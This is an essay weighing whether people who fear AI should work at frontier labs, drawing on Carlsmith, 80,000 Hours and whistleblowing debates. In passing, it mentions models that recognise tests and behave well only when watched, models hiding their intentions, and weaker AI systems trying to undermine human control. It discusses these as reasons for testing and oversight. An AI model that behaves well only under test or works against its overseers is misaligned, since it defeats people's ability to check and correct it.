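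Rogero also thinks an employee can give such a warning only once. Even if the law stops a company from firing her, the company can move her away from sensitive research. So she has reason to save her warning for the right moment, and she may wait until it is too late to matter. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives examples of what employees risk by speaking up. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign its non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. It said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that retaliation is almost impossible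 to prove in a case like this.

Employees can reduce this risk by warning people together. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if it is legal. He tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it remains pending, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). New York's attorney general already invites AI workers to submit confidential complaints through a secure website, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know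 About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

Rogero's last doubt is about the evidence. He expects no single moment when the danger becomes unmistakable, and what looks like proof to a researcher may mean little to a politician. One of Ellen's readers thought employees had nothing to reveal, because everyone knew the labs were trying to build AGI and their current models couldn't yet take over. Ellen replied that waiting for a model that could would leave almost no margin for safety. Ellen wanted employees to expose ordinary wrongdoing now, such as training on copyrighted or illegal material. Judges and regulators understand such offences, so reporting them avoids Rogero's problem. It could put legal pressure on a company, but the public would learn very little from it about the risk of extinction.

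SB 53's broader protection for risk-handling staff also applies only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face would have struggled to show a risk of that size. Sayidali and colleagues say it's unclear whether federal law would have protected her either.

A more modest plan is to join a lab to learn what is going on. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, lists being "close to the action" as a reason to join, since insiders can better understand how companies build these systems and predict what they will do next. Rogero thinks even less of this plan, because confidentiality rules limit what an insider can share. His doubts are strongest for junior recruits. A senior researcher who already has access and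 is willing to lose her job has a much better case for staying, though Rogero would still advise her to leave.

### Refusal as a moral rule

Someone who refuses a lab job for these reasons should join if it turns out that safety staff make AI much safer and hardly speed it up. Other people think taking part would be wrong even then. They believe that nobody may gamble with the lives of everyone on Earth without their consent, and that helping someone do so is wrong even if another person would happily take your place. The philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist offered a job developing weapons, appeals to a similar intuition.

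In his resignation statement, Coxon called entering the final stage of the race a "hubristic gamble" that should not start from "a private company's Slack", its internal chat system. Part of his complaint is that a few employees are making a decision that belongs to everybody. Häggström's taxi passengers would have the same complaint against a driver who jumped the gap without asking them, even if he landed safely.

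Most public appeals to quit mix the moral rule with claims about results. *Do you work at an AI lab?* asks lab employees to resign. When a reader objected that the post ignored how little a few workers could change, the poster replied that the moral appeal was a way to get a practical outcome. Elmore also considers results. In 2016 she thought that safety people should, on balance, join OpenAI. She changed her mind around the launch of ChatGPT, when the companies were clearly racing and had become too big for employees to steer. But she rejects making up for the work with good deeds elsewhere. When a reader suggested that lab employees stay and give more to charity, she said they could earn comparable salaries without directly making the world worse.

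Under the moral rule, you don't have to work out who would replace you or how much you would speed things up. But the rule still depends on the danger being real and large, and you still have to decide what counts as taking part. A safety researcher who spends her days looking for reasons not to release a model can fairly say that she is working against the gamble. Rogero recommends jobs outside the labs at METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which study or test AI systems without building frontier models. A favorable report from an independent tester may reassure a regulator more than anything a company says about itself. If safety jobs at labs are wrong because they reassure people, some of the jobs he recommends have the same problem, though an independent tester is freer to publish bad news.

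Rogero thinks the most urgent work is in policy, and he wants people to prepare concrete proposals for when governments are ready to act. Elmore wants people to campaign in public for regulation. In the thread reported by Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon hoped that the attack on Hugging Face would make American labs more willing to agree on a slower pace. He thought that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he urged other lab researchers to call for different conditions. In the comments on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, people discussed strikes and a union. One reader thought that strikers would lose their jobs. The poster expected a walkout by well-paid AI researchers to attract so much publicity that no company would dare to fire them.

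*A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to a whole company. It proposes that a leading lab close and announce that it is too worried about human extinction to continue. Alternatively, the lab could stop building stronger models and spend all its remaining money on safety research and international coordination. The post concedes that this probably wouldn't produce good regulation by itself. One reader thought most people would assume the company was losing money and wanted an excuse to close, unless it was OpenAI or Anthropic. It would be hard to believe that Anthropic was closing for financial reasons, since Nolan reports that it was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

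## The case for joining

Anthropic stayed open and went public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. People who fear AI but work there or at one of its rivals can defend their choice with either of two claims. The first is that the world is safer with a safety-minded company at the frontier. The second is that a safety-minded person can do good inside an AI company even if the company as a whole does harm. A researcher who wishes OpenAI had never existed could join its safety team for the second reason. Someone who accepts the first claim may still doubt that Anthropic needs her help selling Claude to banks.

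### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model to behave, and also defends the company's existence. Anthropic acknowledges that it is in a "peculiar position", since it thinks AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and is building it anyway. It calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic thinks safety-focused companies should be at the frontier rather than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

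The bet succeeds only if powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it. Anthropic also has to behave better than the company that would otherwise hold its place, by enough to make up for adding a strong competitor to the race. Some evidence suggests that it behaves better, such as its delay of Claude Mythos and its qualified support for SB 1047 when other large developers opposed the bill.

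Anthropic's use of computing power is less impressive. About 6% of what it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That is a small share for a company that justifies itself by its focus on safety, though the figure covers only one week, and some safety work needs little computing power. Even so, it may be far more computing power than a nonprofit could afford. Anthropic spent over $7.3 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to figures in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's share prospectus, though some of that money went on serving customers rather than on research.

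Anthropic's staff also think the company has to keep up with the leaders to do its safety work at all. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside the company, explains that this work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and that a shortage of computing power or a botched training run could put that access at risk. This gives Anthropic a safety reason for nearly anything that keeps it competitive, including raising money, selling Claude and training a stronger model. That makes it hard to say what would persuade its employees that the bet had failed.

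The plans described in the prospectus make this problem worse. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic plans to have AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He concludes that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Yet *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, in The Business Times, observes that more powerful models are also more likely to act in unexpected or dangerous ways.

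Critics think Anthropic's bet has already failed. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies would compete to be safer. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that its researchers instead sped up AI and set a bad example. The charge that they set a bad example is too sweeping, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar safety policies soon after Anthropic did. It is harder to dismiss the charge that they sped up AI. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* was scared that OpenAI and Anthropic, "the two ostensibly safety-minded orgs", were speeding up AI by racing each other.

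### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about whether advanced AI would seek power or scheme against the people training it. In the essay announcing his move to Anthropic in November 2025, he defends both claims but relies mainly on the second.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is "net positive in expectation", meaning that it does more good than harm on average across possible outcomes. A frontier company can do some useful things better than outsiders can. It can run alignment experiments on the most capable models and share the results, demonstrate alarming behaviour, and argue for regulation with the authority of an industry leader. Once AI is good enough at research, the company can also use a great deal of it for alignment work. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their benefits outweigh the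 harm it does by adding to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

Two of his footnotes weaken this conclusion. In one, he warns that imagining a world without Anthropic means also imagining what its staff would be doing instead. If they had spread out across governments, nonprofits and other labs, that world might have a stronger safety effort than it first seems to. In the other, he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. The same concern applies to stopping in an emergency, which would be the most valuable thing a company could do and also the most costly.

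Carlsmith is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does more good than harm, but he says this is "not a decisive crux" for whether he should work there. He knows safety-minded people at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there. He has the same intuition about people who work on safety at Anthropic, such as Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez.

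This is a reasonable view of jobs in general. A safety researcher at a bad company is responsible for the harm her own work adds or prevents, not for all the harm the company does. But Carlsmith supports the view mostly with his intuitions about people he knows, and most people find it easier to see the good in a friend's job than in a stranger's. He also leaves largely open whether a moral rule could forbid such work even when it does good.

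### Joining a company that might destroy humanity

Carlsmith thinks there is a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy the entire future of the human species. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause, or play an important role in, human extinction or people's permanent loss of control over their future. He also thinks that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

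He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could, and this left him more pessimistic. He summarized the plan as getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that people could control superintelligence without having to make major scientific advances very quickly. Otherwise, they would have to rely on AI systems weaker than superintelligence to make those advances. People would have little experience with these systems and would struggle to check their work, and some of the systems might be trying to undermine human control. Researchers could not learn by trial and error from the most dangerous failures, because a single one might leave no chance to try again. They would also be under intense commercial and political pressure.

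Carlsmith does not think cures for diseases or faster economic growth currently justify this risk. He accepts only one kind of reason for trying to build superintelligence, that somebody else will build it otherwise. Even then, he thinks the better answer in principle is capability restraint, which means limiting or halting frontier development through coordination and enforcement. He wants the world to use this restraint until people understand far better how to make superintelligence safe.

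He can believe all this and still join Anthropic because he separates what the world should allow from what one company or person should do while the world allows it. He writes that in a wiser world, nobody would let Anthropic or its rivals do what they are doing. But if Anthropic shut down tomorrow, the others would continue, and some would race ahead whatever anyone else did, so he doesn't treat the race as an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, someone could think that no country should have nuclear weapons and still design locks that prevent an accidental launch. But this comparison is too favorable to the labs, because safety research sometimes makes AI more powerful, while a lock doesn't do that for a bomb.

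The high probability of disaster makes every job that changes that probability more important, for good or ill, so it doesn't by itself count against Carlsmith's job. Some people would say that this kind of work belongs outside the labs, because the companies have strong reasons to resist restraint. Carlsmith replies that restraint mostly provides time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He also thinks insiders can help bring restraint about, for example by sharing evidence of danger that only their company has.

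He accepts that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race unilaterally and devote everything to advocacy or public alignment research, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked what conditions would make dropping out a good idea, but the essay doesn't specify any. Without such conditions, an employee who planned to leave if Anthropic failed to stop could easily keep putting off the decision.

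One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Carlsmith's essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", though Carlsmith concludes the opposite. The critic thought his answers to the objections were much weaker than the objections, and accused him of using strained reasoning to justify taking the job. Another reader replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. Forum readers mostly disagreed with the critic, by 16 votes to 3 at one point, but more of them also disagreed with Carlsmith's post than agreed with it.

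The accusation about his motives is impossible to check, but the critic's better point is that Carlsmith could have opposed the race directly, as a lobbyist, diplomat or public advocate for an international treaty on AI. Carlsmith says that restraint is the real solution but not the current focus of his work. He may have had good reasons to think he would do less good as a diplomat. But he declines to explain how he compared the job with his alternatives, even though he says that much of his uncertainty was about that comparison. His concessions are compatible with his conclusion that a job at Anthropic can do good, but the essay doesn't show that this job was better than campaigning for restraint.

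### Talent, free speech and endorsement

Carlsmith also concedes that having many worried people work for the same company exposes the safety community to "a particular point of failure". If Anthropic abandoned its principles or fell far behind, a large part of the field's talent would be in the wrong place. He answers that the concentration also has benefits, since he will have more colleagues who care about the same problems. Beyond that, he says he is "mostly just biting the bullet".

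That is honest, but it does not solve the problem, because each recruit can truthfully say that she adds very little to the concentration and that her own job is a good fit, and the company can still end up with far too much of the field. Anthropic also grew from more than 800 employees in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, to about 5,300 by the autumn of 2026. Most of the newcomers are probably not safety researchers, so the worried staff may have less influence inside the company even as their number grows.

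Carlsmith wanted to keep writing in public, and he agreed terms with Anthropic before he joined. He needs its approval for writing specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he will tell its communications staff what he is planning. He also expects some informal pressure, and says he would treat losing his ability to speak freely in public as a strong reason to leave.

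These terms are much better than the silence Elmore fears. Carlsmith said publicly that his new employer might help cause human extinction, after showing the essay to its communications staff. But the terms protect his general opinions better than they protect what he learns on the job. He needs permission to write about Claude's character, the subject he knows most about. He also has access to confidential information, but he doesn't expect this to affect his writing on the broader issues very much.

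Carlsmith's move to Anthropic could also make people trust the company more than they should. He accepts that the move is a real sign of approval, because he feels better about working there than he would at some of its competitors. He tries to limit what people read into it by listing his disagreements. He is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic seems to be, and he thinks he might push harder for regulation. He says it was bad that Anthropic once used secret non-disparagement agreements, and he does not feel obliged to defend the company in future.

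Readers of Carlsmith's essay will understand what he does and doesn't endorse, but it is long and has 25 footnotes. Many more people will hear only that a well-known writer on AI risk has joined Anthropic, and that news will reassure them in the way Ellen says safety staff do. Carlsmith concedes that some of this reassurance may be inevitable.

### What insiders can do

Lab employees can study a model long before the public can use it. They can compare versions from different stages of training, examine what happens inside the network, and test the model before the final safeguards are in place. This access matters more as models get better at recognising tests. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's prospectus called this problem "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Outsiders who see only a model's answers can't easily tell whether it behaves well in general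 or only when it recognises a test.

Employees no longer have this access entirely to themselves. Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. If these evaluators get enough access and can publish what they find, researchers could study unreleased models without working for the company that makes them.

Insiders also help decide which dangerous abilities should trigger stronger protections, and what those protections should be. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known result, though the company can revise it. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap adds public goals for preventing people from stealing or misusing its models and for keeping the models from causing harm on their own. Outsiders can propose such rules, but a company's staff decide which tests to run and whether the results are worrying enough to call for stronger protections.

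*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is a concrete result of inside access. Carlsmith worked on it with Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, and *What Even Is This Timeline*, a commentary by an outside reader, refers to the writers as "Askell, Carlsmith, et al." The document contains a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it describes values and explains the reasons for them. A clever enough AI could find loopholes in any list of rules, so the writers hope that Claude will learn a general character and apply it in situations nobody foresaw. The outside reader found it terrifying that anyone had to try this, but was a little hopeful because it seemed possible at all.

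Someone outside Anthropic could have written a document like this, but only Anthropic could use it to train Claude. Anthropic says the text "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but that Claude does not always live up to it. Carlsmith had been at the company for about two months when the document came out, so it is hard to know how much he influenced it.

It is also unclear how much the document reduces the risk of extinction. Carlsmith himself raises the main doubt, which is that most of the danger from misaligned AI probably comes from systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions don't help much with those. Making an AI follow a rule against taking over the world is much harder than writing one. He has some sympathy with this argument but still thinks the work is worth trying. An AI could do great harm by following badly chosen instructions, and there may be a large grey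 area between obeying the document and defying it. The text may also affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

### The argument from money

A person can also get very rich working at a successful lab and spend the money on safety. This argument can hold even if someone else would do the same work in her place. If an engineer who would have given her shares to AI safety turns down a job, her replacement may do the same engineering but will probably spend his shares on something else.

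*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the commitments that Anthropic, its employees and its founders had made by the time the company went public, partly using estimates by the news site TechCrunch. At the offer price of $83 a share, the commitments were worth roughly the following amounts.

| Commitment | Approximate value | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of Anthropic | $70 billion | Anthropic has not announced when the fund will give money away |
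| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $46 billion | The total depends on employees keeping their pledges |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | The founders can revoke it and have not settled who will receive the money |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching scheme. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. A longer-serving employee who pledges shares worth $1 million can therefore direct $4 million to charity.

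These sums are much larger than what AI safety has received so far. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A tenth of the employees' pledges and the matching gifts would give AI safety about $6.6 billion.

Nobody knows whether it will get that much. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that TechCrunch's interviews suggested the money would probably go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. But effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare, and Dario Amodei has linked the founders' pledge mainly to his fear that AI will concentrate wealth.

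Anthropic's early commitments are similarly mixed. Canelakes lists $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and a $40 million gift in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The last is the gift on her list most relevant to catastrophic risk, but it came from the company rather than its employees.

The main objection to the argument from money is that the donations depend on Anthropic's success. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would have made the seven founders' pledge worth about $21 billion. By November the pledge was worth more than five times as much, because investors expected Anthropic to sell far more AI. If governments halted frontier development, the shares would probably fall sharply, and an employee who had funded a campaign for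 the halt would have less left to donate. Charities that hope for her money also have a reason to soften their criticism of Anthropic.

Giving up personal profit removes only part of this problem. KSL reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The nonprofit still has more to give if Anthropic does well. Carlsmith said in his essay that he would try to live so that he could leave comfortably even if his shares lost their value. When a reader pressed him on the conflict of interest, he replied that he would accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. He mentioned donations, but also security and helping his family.

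Donors can pledge shares without giving up influence over the company. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), a founder can give away up to 98% of the shares he held when Anthropic went public and still help direct the founders' controlling vote. Employees get special votes on certain matters, and Mowshowitz says these are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. So an employee who wants Anthropic to be more careful has another reason to pledge, though her votes will have little effect unless many of her colleagues agree.

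The argument from money is much stronger for people who joined early than for anyone joining now. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, about a twenty-fourth of its value when it went public. To grow that much again, it would have to be worth more than $36 trillion, which exceeds the annual output of the United States economy. A new recruit also gets the smaller donation match. She can still earn a high salary and give much of it away, but she is unlikely to have a fortune to donate. The case for joining therefore has to rest mostly on the work she would do there.

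## The case for judging each job separately

A frontier lab may employ one engineer to train a bigger model, another to stop spies from stealing it, and a third to find out whether it deceives people. The careers charity 80,000 Hours thinks that somebody who fears AI should treat these as very different jobs. In its career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially rewritten in August 2024), it considers some lab jobs among the best anywhere for reducing the risk from AI, but thinks the vast majority mainly help the company succeed and bring dangerous AI closer.

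### The rule of thumb and its exceptions

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours tells readers to avoid a job if one of its main effects is to hasten transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society drastically. It considers this rule "pretty reasonable" while nobody knows how to build such AI safely. The rule covers sales, recruitment and fundraising as well as research.

But 80,000 Hours doesn't always treat the rule as decisive, mainly because it thinks some jobs prevent more harm than they cause. For example, it accepts that RLHF arguably sped up the whole field, but still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall. It also accepts that faster progress might sometimes help. If chips keep piling up while AI researchers hold back, a developer could later use them all at once and make a sudden leap, leaving little time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones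 but are still harmless. OpenAI has used this argument to defend moving quickly, though 80,000 Hours thinks Altman's efforts to expand the supply of computing power undermine it. A careful company that stays ahead might also keep reckless ones out of the field.

People could use the arguments for speed to excuse almost any job at a company they like. To guard against this, 80,000 Hours tells readers to avoid ordinary lab jobs, such as selling models or making them bigger, unless they trust the company enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good". Even Carlsmith might fail that test, since he thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important role in human extinction.

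A company's character matters much more for some jobs than for others. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is worthwhile even at an irresponsible company, but that working in its communications department is not. It advises applicants to look at what a company has spent money on or given up. Employees are a less reliable guide because they tend to already believe in the company's decisions.

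Whether to take a job also depends on the applicant. 80,000 Hours wants her to understand the risks well, resist social pressure better than most people, and be able to afford to quit. It also advises her to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company.

80,000 Hours is itself connected to Anthropic through its largest funder, Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving before he joined Anthropic, and he is married to Anthropic's president. 80,000 Hours discloses the marriage in a footnote. Its advice about lab jobs has become stricter over time, so there's no obvious sign of bias, but readers should know about the connection when the charity advertises jobs at Anthropic.

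### Which jobs speed AI up most

In the 2024 version of its review, 80,000 Hours roughly ranked lab work by how much it brings transformative AI closer. Scaling up models, data and computing power came first, followed by better network designs, more efficient algorithms and higher-quality data. *Post-training*, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, and building applications ranked lower. The charity put safety, policy and security jobs last and thought some of them might slow AI down.

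One argument for judging each job separately was that the next generation of models would improve mostly through scale, data and better algorithms. Post-training made better products, which attracted investment, but it seemed to do less to advance the underlying technology.

Part of this ranking was out of date within about a month of the rewrite. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained after pretraining with a large amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers. On a difficult American school mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't publish enough to show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a cleaner comparison in January 2025. It applied only reinforcement learning to a single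 pretrained model, and the score on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

An engineer who uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at mathematics or programming therefore belongs near the top of the ranking, beside the people who scale up pretraining. So does someone at Mechanize who builds simulated workplaces for this training. Someone who adjusts a chatbot's tone still belongs lower down. The bottom of the ranking needs less revision, since guarding a model's weights does no more to make it capable than it did in 2024.

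An expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* had suggested a test that should stay useful for longer, which is whether the work removes a bottleneck on the way to AGI. The expert's main example was making it more efficient to train large models that understand the world. Aligning an existing model makes it more useful, but the expert thought it adds almost nothing to the underlying model's understanding. By this test, if reinforcement learning is what now limits progress, work on it is among the most dangerous kinds, even if a lab classifies it as post-training.

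### What the anonymous experts advised

80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people with a range of views whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven replied, and the charity published their answers in full, without names or a tally. By a rough count, four leaned towards allowing such jobs, four leaned against, and three thought it depended mainly on the project or on the precautions people took. Eleven answers from a hand-picked group can't show what the whole field believed, but some of the arguments are good.

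The best argument against these jobs came from an expert who thought some safety problems have to be solved one step after another over a certain number of years. Suppose, for illustration, that such a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and that humanity can last only five years after inventing AGI. Those five years are enough to solve half the problem, so people need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. Anyone who brings AGI a year closer takes away one of those ten years, and having better models to experiment on might not make up for the lost time. The expert advised people not to advance capabilities, or to do so only in private if alignment research required it.

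An expert on the other side reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds about a six-thousandth to the field's work. In return, the safety community gains somebody who understands the technology and may rise high enough to influence a lab. This calculation assumes that all researchers contribute equally. Another of the eleven thought that top engineers and researchers each account for a lot of progress, and a person who can get a job at a frontier lab is probably not an average conference author. 80,000 Hours quotes the calculation in its review but is wary of it, because people can use such reasoning to justify unethical actions.

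Several experts were less worried about beginners. One thought a junior employee probably gains enough skill to outweigh the harm she does by advancing capabilities. This expert worried more about senior jobs in fundraising or publicity, which help the company a lot but teach little that is useful for safety. Another would approve of a capabilities job as training only if the employee kept friends who worry about AI and kept reading about the risk. Otherwise, she might come to think the danger was overblown without hearing an argument that would have convinced her at the start.

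One expert thought capabilities work at a large lab was acceptable for people who could make rival labs trust each other more. Lowering by 1% one lab's estimate of the chance that another would betray it would be enough, the expert said, but 0.1% might be too little. Nobody can measure their own effect on trust between companies that precisely. The expert advised people to stay out of capabilities research altogether if they couldn't judge whether they were helping.

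### How the advice has changed since 2023

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours was more encouraging. It wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", and it expected many jobs that advance capabilities, especially junior ones, to do no harm. For people early in their careers, it thought the skills and connections they gained were generally more important than the direct effects of their work. In a summary titled *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, it wrote that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk and listed the chance to shape a lab's approach as another advantage.

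The 2024 version says "some roles" instead, and adds that the hope of influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. The change was mainly due to events at OpenAI. Its board had removed Altman for alleged dishonesty, and he had returned after employees threatened to leave. In the spring of 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned over a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly did not provide it, and it then dissolved the team. That May, OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements became public.

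Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, published a book in May 2026 that the charity describes as a completely revised edition of its career guide, with a large new section on AI (80,000 Hours, 2026). In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview released the same day, his short answer on lab jobs was still "it's complicated". He thought the labs were some of the best places for technical safety research, partly because their staff can apply results to the product, but he also said Redwood Research had done excellent work outside them.

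Todd thought much of the disagreement about lab jobs came from different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. People who think alignment research cannot work want an indefinite pause, and a job at a lab does little to bring one about. People who expect humanity to survive are more eager to join a lab and improve the odds. Todd wanted some people to work towards a temporary pause and others to prepare in case it never comes.

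He was suspicious of anyone who concluded that the most useful job happened to be at a famous, fast-growing company with very high pay. He wanted such people to have a concrete plan and a reason to carry it out inside a lab. Most people who disagree with their company's mission leave within a couple of years, he said, so most people should choose a company whose mission they share. He would still like every leading lab to employ some people worried about safety, but he wasn't sure that enough people could do this well.

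Todd also gives less weight to long training than he would if AGI were far away. Becoming 20% more productive makes up for a year of training in about five years, so he thinks the training is still worth doing, but its benefit shrinks as the critical years get closer. This weakens one of the main reasons 80,000 Hours gave in 2023 for starting at a lab. An engineer who spends three years on capabilities before moving to safety has to make up for those years as well as for speeding up AI development.

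### The dispute over the job board

80,000 Hours also advertises lab jobs on a job board, which described its listings as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems". Remmelt Ellen, who thinks even safety jobs at labs do harm, complained to the charity by email in May 2023 and publicly in early 2024 about listings that had little to do with safety, such as IT support at OpenAI. Each time, the charity removed one listing. It defended the others, saying that even a lab job outside safety could be the best career step for some readers.

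On 3 July 2024, the forum user Raemon called on the charity 80,000 Hours to drop every OpenAI job in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024). The post cited OpenAI's broken promise of computing power, its non-disparagement agreements and Altman's reported dishonesty with his board. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good at OpenAI, but argued that they would need unusual skill and independence, and that a public job board was the wrong way to find them.

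Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied within two hours. He too had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, and the charity had already cut its OpenAI listings to security jobs and direct safety work. But he denied that listing a job meant endorsing the employer. He argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models. He also thought its safety researchers could do important work even if they lacked power inside the company.

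That is a good defence of taking some of these jobs, but a weaker defence of advertising them. A user called Elizabeth asked who could do valuable safety work at OpenAI but would need a job board to find out about the role. Jeff Kaufman, who had defended listing jobs at harmful organisations, agreed that the right people for those safety roles almost certainly knew about them already. Elizabeth made an exception for security, because a security specialist might never have thought of applying to OpenAI.

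In August the charity changed the note beside OpenAI's jobs. It replaced "recommends" with "posts" in describing what it does with particular jobs, and it mentioned concerns about doing harm and about OpenAI's treatment of its staff. Raemon called this an improvement, but it did not meet the wider demand to stop advertising lab jobs. In a July comment on Raemon's post, Ellen had counted 33 Anthropic jobs still on the board.

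### One engineer with three job offers

Suppose an engineer who is good at running large computer systems gets three offers from the same lab. One is in pretraining, where she would make training runs more efficient. 80,000 Hours would tell her to refuse it unless she thinks extremely well of the company, and it doesn't accept the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. The experts who worry less about beginners taking such jobs might approve if she were doing it to learn, but she already has the skills.

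In the security job, she would stop people from stealing the model's weights. A thief would have a frontier model without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards. Preventing theft reduces the danger even if the lab is careless. It also protects the lab's lead over its rivals, and therefore its income, so as a side effect the job may speed AI up a little. She mostly needs to ask whether she would be good at security, since the lab might otherwise hire a better specialist.

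The alignment job is the hardest to judge. If the job is to test whether the lab's newest model hides its intentions, she has to be inside the lab to do it, and a bad result might stop a dangerous release. If the job is to train the model to follow customers' instructions more reliably, her work might mainly improve the product. She should ask what the team has published recently, who decides what happens to its results, and whether she could do the same research elsewhere on a model with public weights. If she could, she has no good answer to Todd's question about why she needs to be at a lab.

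On these facts, the security job is the safest choice if she is able to do it, and the alignment job could be better if the answers are good. At a lab whose leaders ignore safety, the security job would keep most of its value, but the alignment job would lose much of its value because the leaders might not act on what she found.

### When the job is hard to judge or changes

All of this assumes that she knows what she will work on and that the lab won't change it. Ellen's warning about managers who reassign staff applies especially to this engineer, because she also knows how to run training. 80,000 Hours advises readers to act if their role changes for the worse. It has heard of companies encouraging applicants for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks to try for other roles.

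It can also be hard to tell from an advertisement what a job involves. Raemon examined one for an alignment researcher at OpenAI, whose duties included writing efficient code for training models. The ideal applicant would want to "push the frontiers of what state-of-the-art language models can accomplish". Raemon put the chance that this was really a capabilities job at 60%. Barnes trusted OpenAI's description of the team, which was looking for ways to make AI follow human intentions once people could no longer supervise it directly. Barnes would reconsider if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI gave it a goal with less focus on safety. That test is useful, but a researcher relying on it could spend a year in the wrong job before finding out.

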